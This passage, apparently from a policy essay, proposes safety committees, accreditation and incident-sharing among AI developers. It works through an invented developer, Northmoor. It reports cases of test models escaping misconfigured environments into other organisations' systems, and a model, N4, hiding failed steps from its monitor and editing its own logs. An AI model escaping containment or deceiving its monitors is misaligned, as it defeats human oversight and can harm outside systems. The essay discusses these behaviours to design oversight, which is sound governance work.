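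The government may hesitate too, especially if its own agencies use the company's models. Requiring the accreditor to publish each referral after 30 days would partly address this. Officials could still decide not to act, but the public would be able to see that they hadn't.

### A network of committees

In 2026, several companies had the same kind of accident within a few months. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Charnock and colleagues describe three incidents at Anthropic, in which internal models on cybersecurity tests reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and got into other organisations' systems. In August, news reports described a similar case at Meta. An early warning from whichever committee noticed the problem first might have helped the other companies.

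Developers could find flaws in their test environments much sooner if they shared their discoveries. Suppose each of six developers has a 5% chance per month of discovering a particular flaw. A developer working alone would take 20 months on average to find it, while six that shared their discoveries would take about four. This assumes that they search independently and that nobody hides a discovery, so the real gain would be smaller.

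Committees could also share precedents. A committee deciding whether a model may edit its own monitoring code could look up how others decided and why, which might make verdicts more consistent than those of the animal care committees. Each committee could include a member from another company's committee, or at least someone who has served on one. This member would know what a normal answer from the engineers sounds like and wouldn't depend on local managers for promotion.

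Sharing precedents also spreads mistakes. If the first committee to see a new kind of monitoring wrongly approves it, five others may approve it too, and the shared blind spots of the earlier model get worse. The accreditor could reduce this risk by asking each committee to record its own view before reading the precedents, and by keeping the accreditor's planted flaws out of the shared files.

Leaks are another risk, because a notice about how agents escaped would also help attackers. The accreditor could first send the committees a short warning with instructions for checking their own systems, and hold back the details until everyone had fixed the flaw.

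Competition law limits what the committees may tell each other. If six competitors agreed to delay a type of model, they could look like a cartel restricting supply, whatever their motives. Cohere's chief executive has already used the word "cartel" about their standards body. The committees should therefore share incidents and methods but not launch dates, and each should make its own decision. Putting one company's staff on another's committee is hard to reconcile with these limits, because they would see a competitor's unreleased models. Retired staff and academics would be safer choices, though they would know less about current systems.

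### One developer, from application to a contested release

Northmoor, an invented developer with 1,200 employees, has a safety committee of four employees and three outsiders. When Northmoor applies for accreditation in January, its charter lets the committee veto releases but only advise on training and internal use. The accreditor won't inspect until the board extends the veto to both and agrees to give 60 days' notice of any change to the charter.

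In March, five inspectors chosen by lot spend two weeks at the company. They check 240 new model permissions against the committee's approvals and find 11 that the committee hadn't approved, because an engineering team thought renewals didn't need approval. Two of the 30 security events that the committee should have heard about were never reported to it. One member tells the inspectors that she stopped raising objections after a dispute about her bonus. They can't establish whether her objections caused the dispute, but the accreditor requires Northmoor to move decisions on members' bonuses from the head of product to the board.

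Over the next six months, the inspectors submit 20 flawed proposals and 20 sound ones. The committee catches 17 of the flawed proposals and wrongly refuses two sound ones. In all three flawed proposals it missed, the safety results came from an earlier version of the model, so the committee hires an engineer to check model versions. In October, it receives accreditation for one year, and the accreditor publishes the conditions.

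The following January, Northmoor wants to release a model called N4. The committee's staff rerun some of the safety tests, and in 4 of 50 runs N4 hides a failed step from its monitor. The committee votes four to three against the release. The chief executive objects that all four failures came from one unrealistic scenario and that a competitor will launch in two weeks.

He also cites the planted tests as evidence against the committee. In them, the committee catches 85% of flawed proposals and refuses 10% of sound ones. If one release in ten is dangerous, then out of 1,000 releases it would refuse 85 dangerous ones and 90 safe ones, so a refusal would be right only about half the time. The chair accepts the arithmetic but argues that a 50% chance of danger is a good reason to run more tests, and that only about 2% of approved releases would be dangerous, compared with 10% without review.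 Neither of them can be sure that rates from routine proposals apply to a flagship model.

Northmoor appeals to a three-member panel from the accreditor's list, and the panel has ten days to decide. Meanwhile, the chief executive offers N4 to 40 business customers as a "preview". The accreditor receives an automatic list of every model that outsiders can use, so it finds out the next morning. Under the charter, any use by customers is a release, so the preview is an override. The accreditor publishes a notice and transfers approval of Northmoor's new work to a substitute panel. Two days later the preview is still running, so the accreditor refers the case to the government. The chief executive ends the preview before officials can get a court order.

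The appeal panel orders 200 more test runs in other scenarios and finds three more hidden failures, all involving a tool that lets N4 edit its own logs. The panel allows the company to release N4 without that tool. N4 goes on sale five weeks late and three weeks after the competitor's model. Nobody will ever know whether the full version would have hurt anyone. The committee records a 3% chance of a serious incident within 90 days for the version on sale, and the inspectors will check that forecast when the accreditation comes up for renewal in the autumn.
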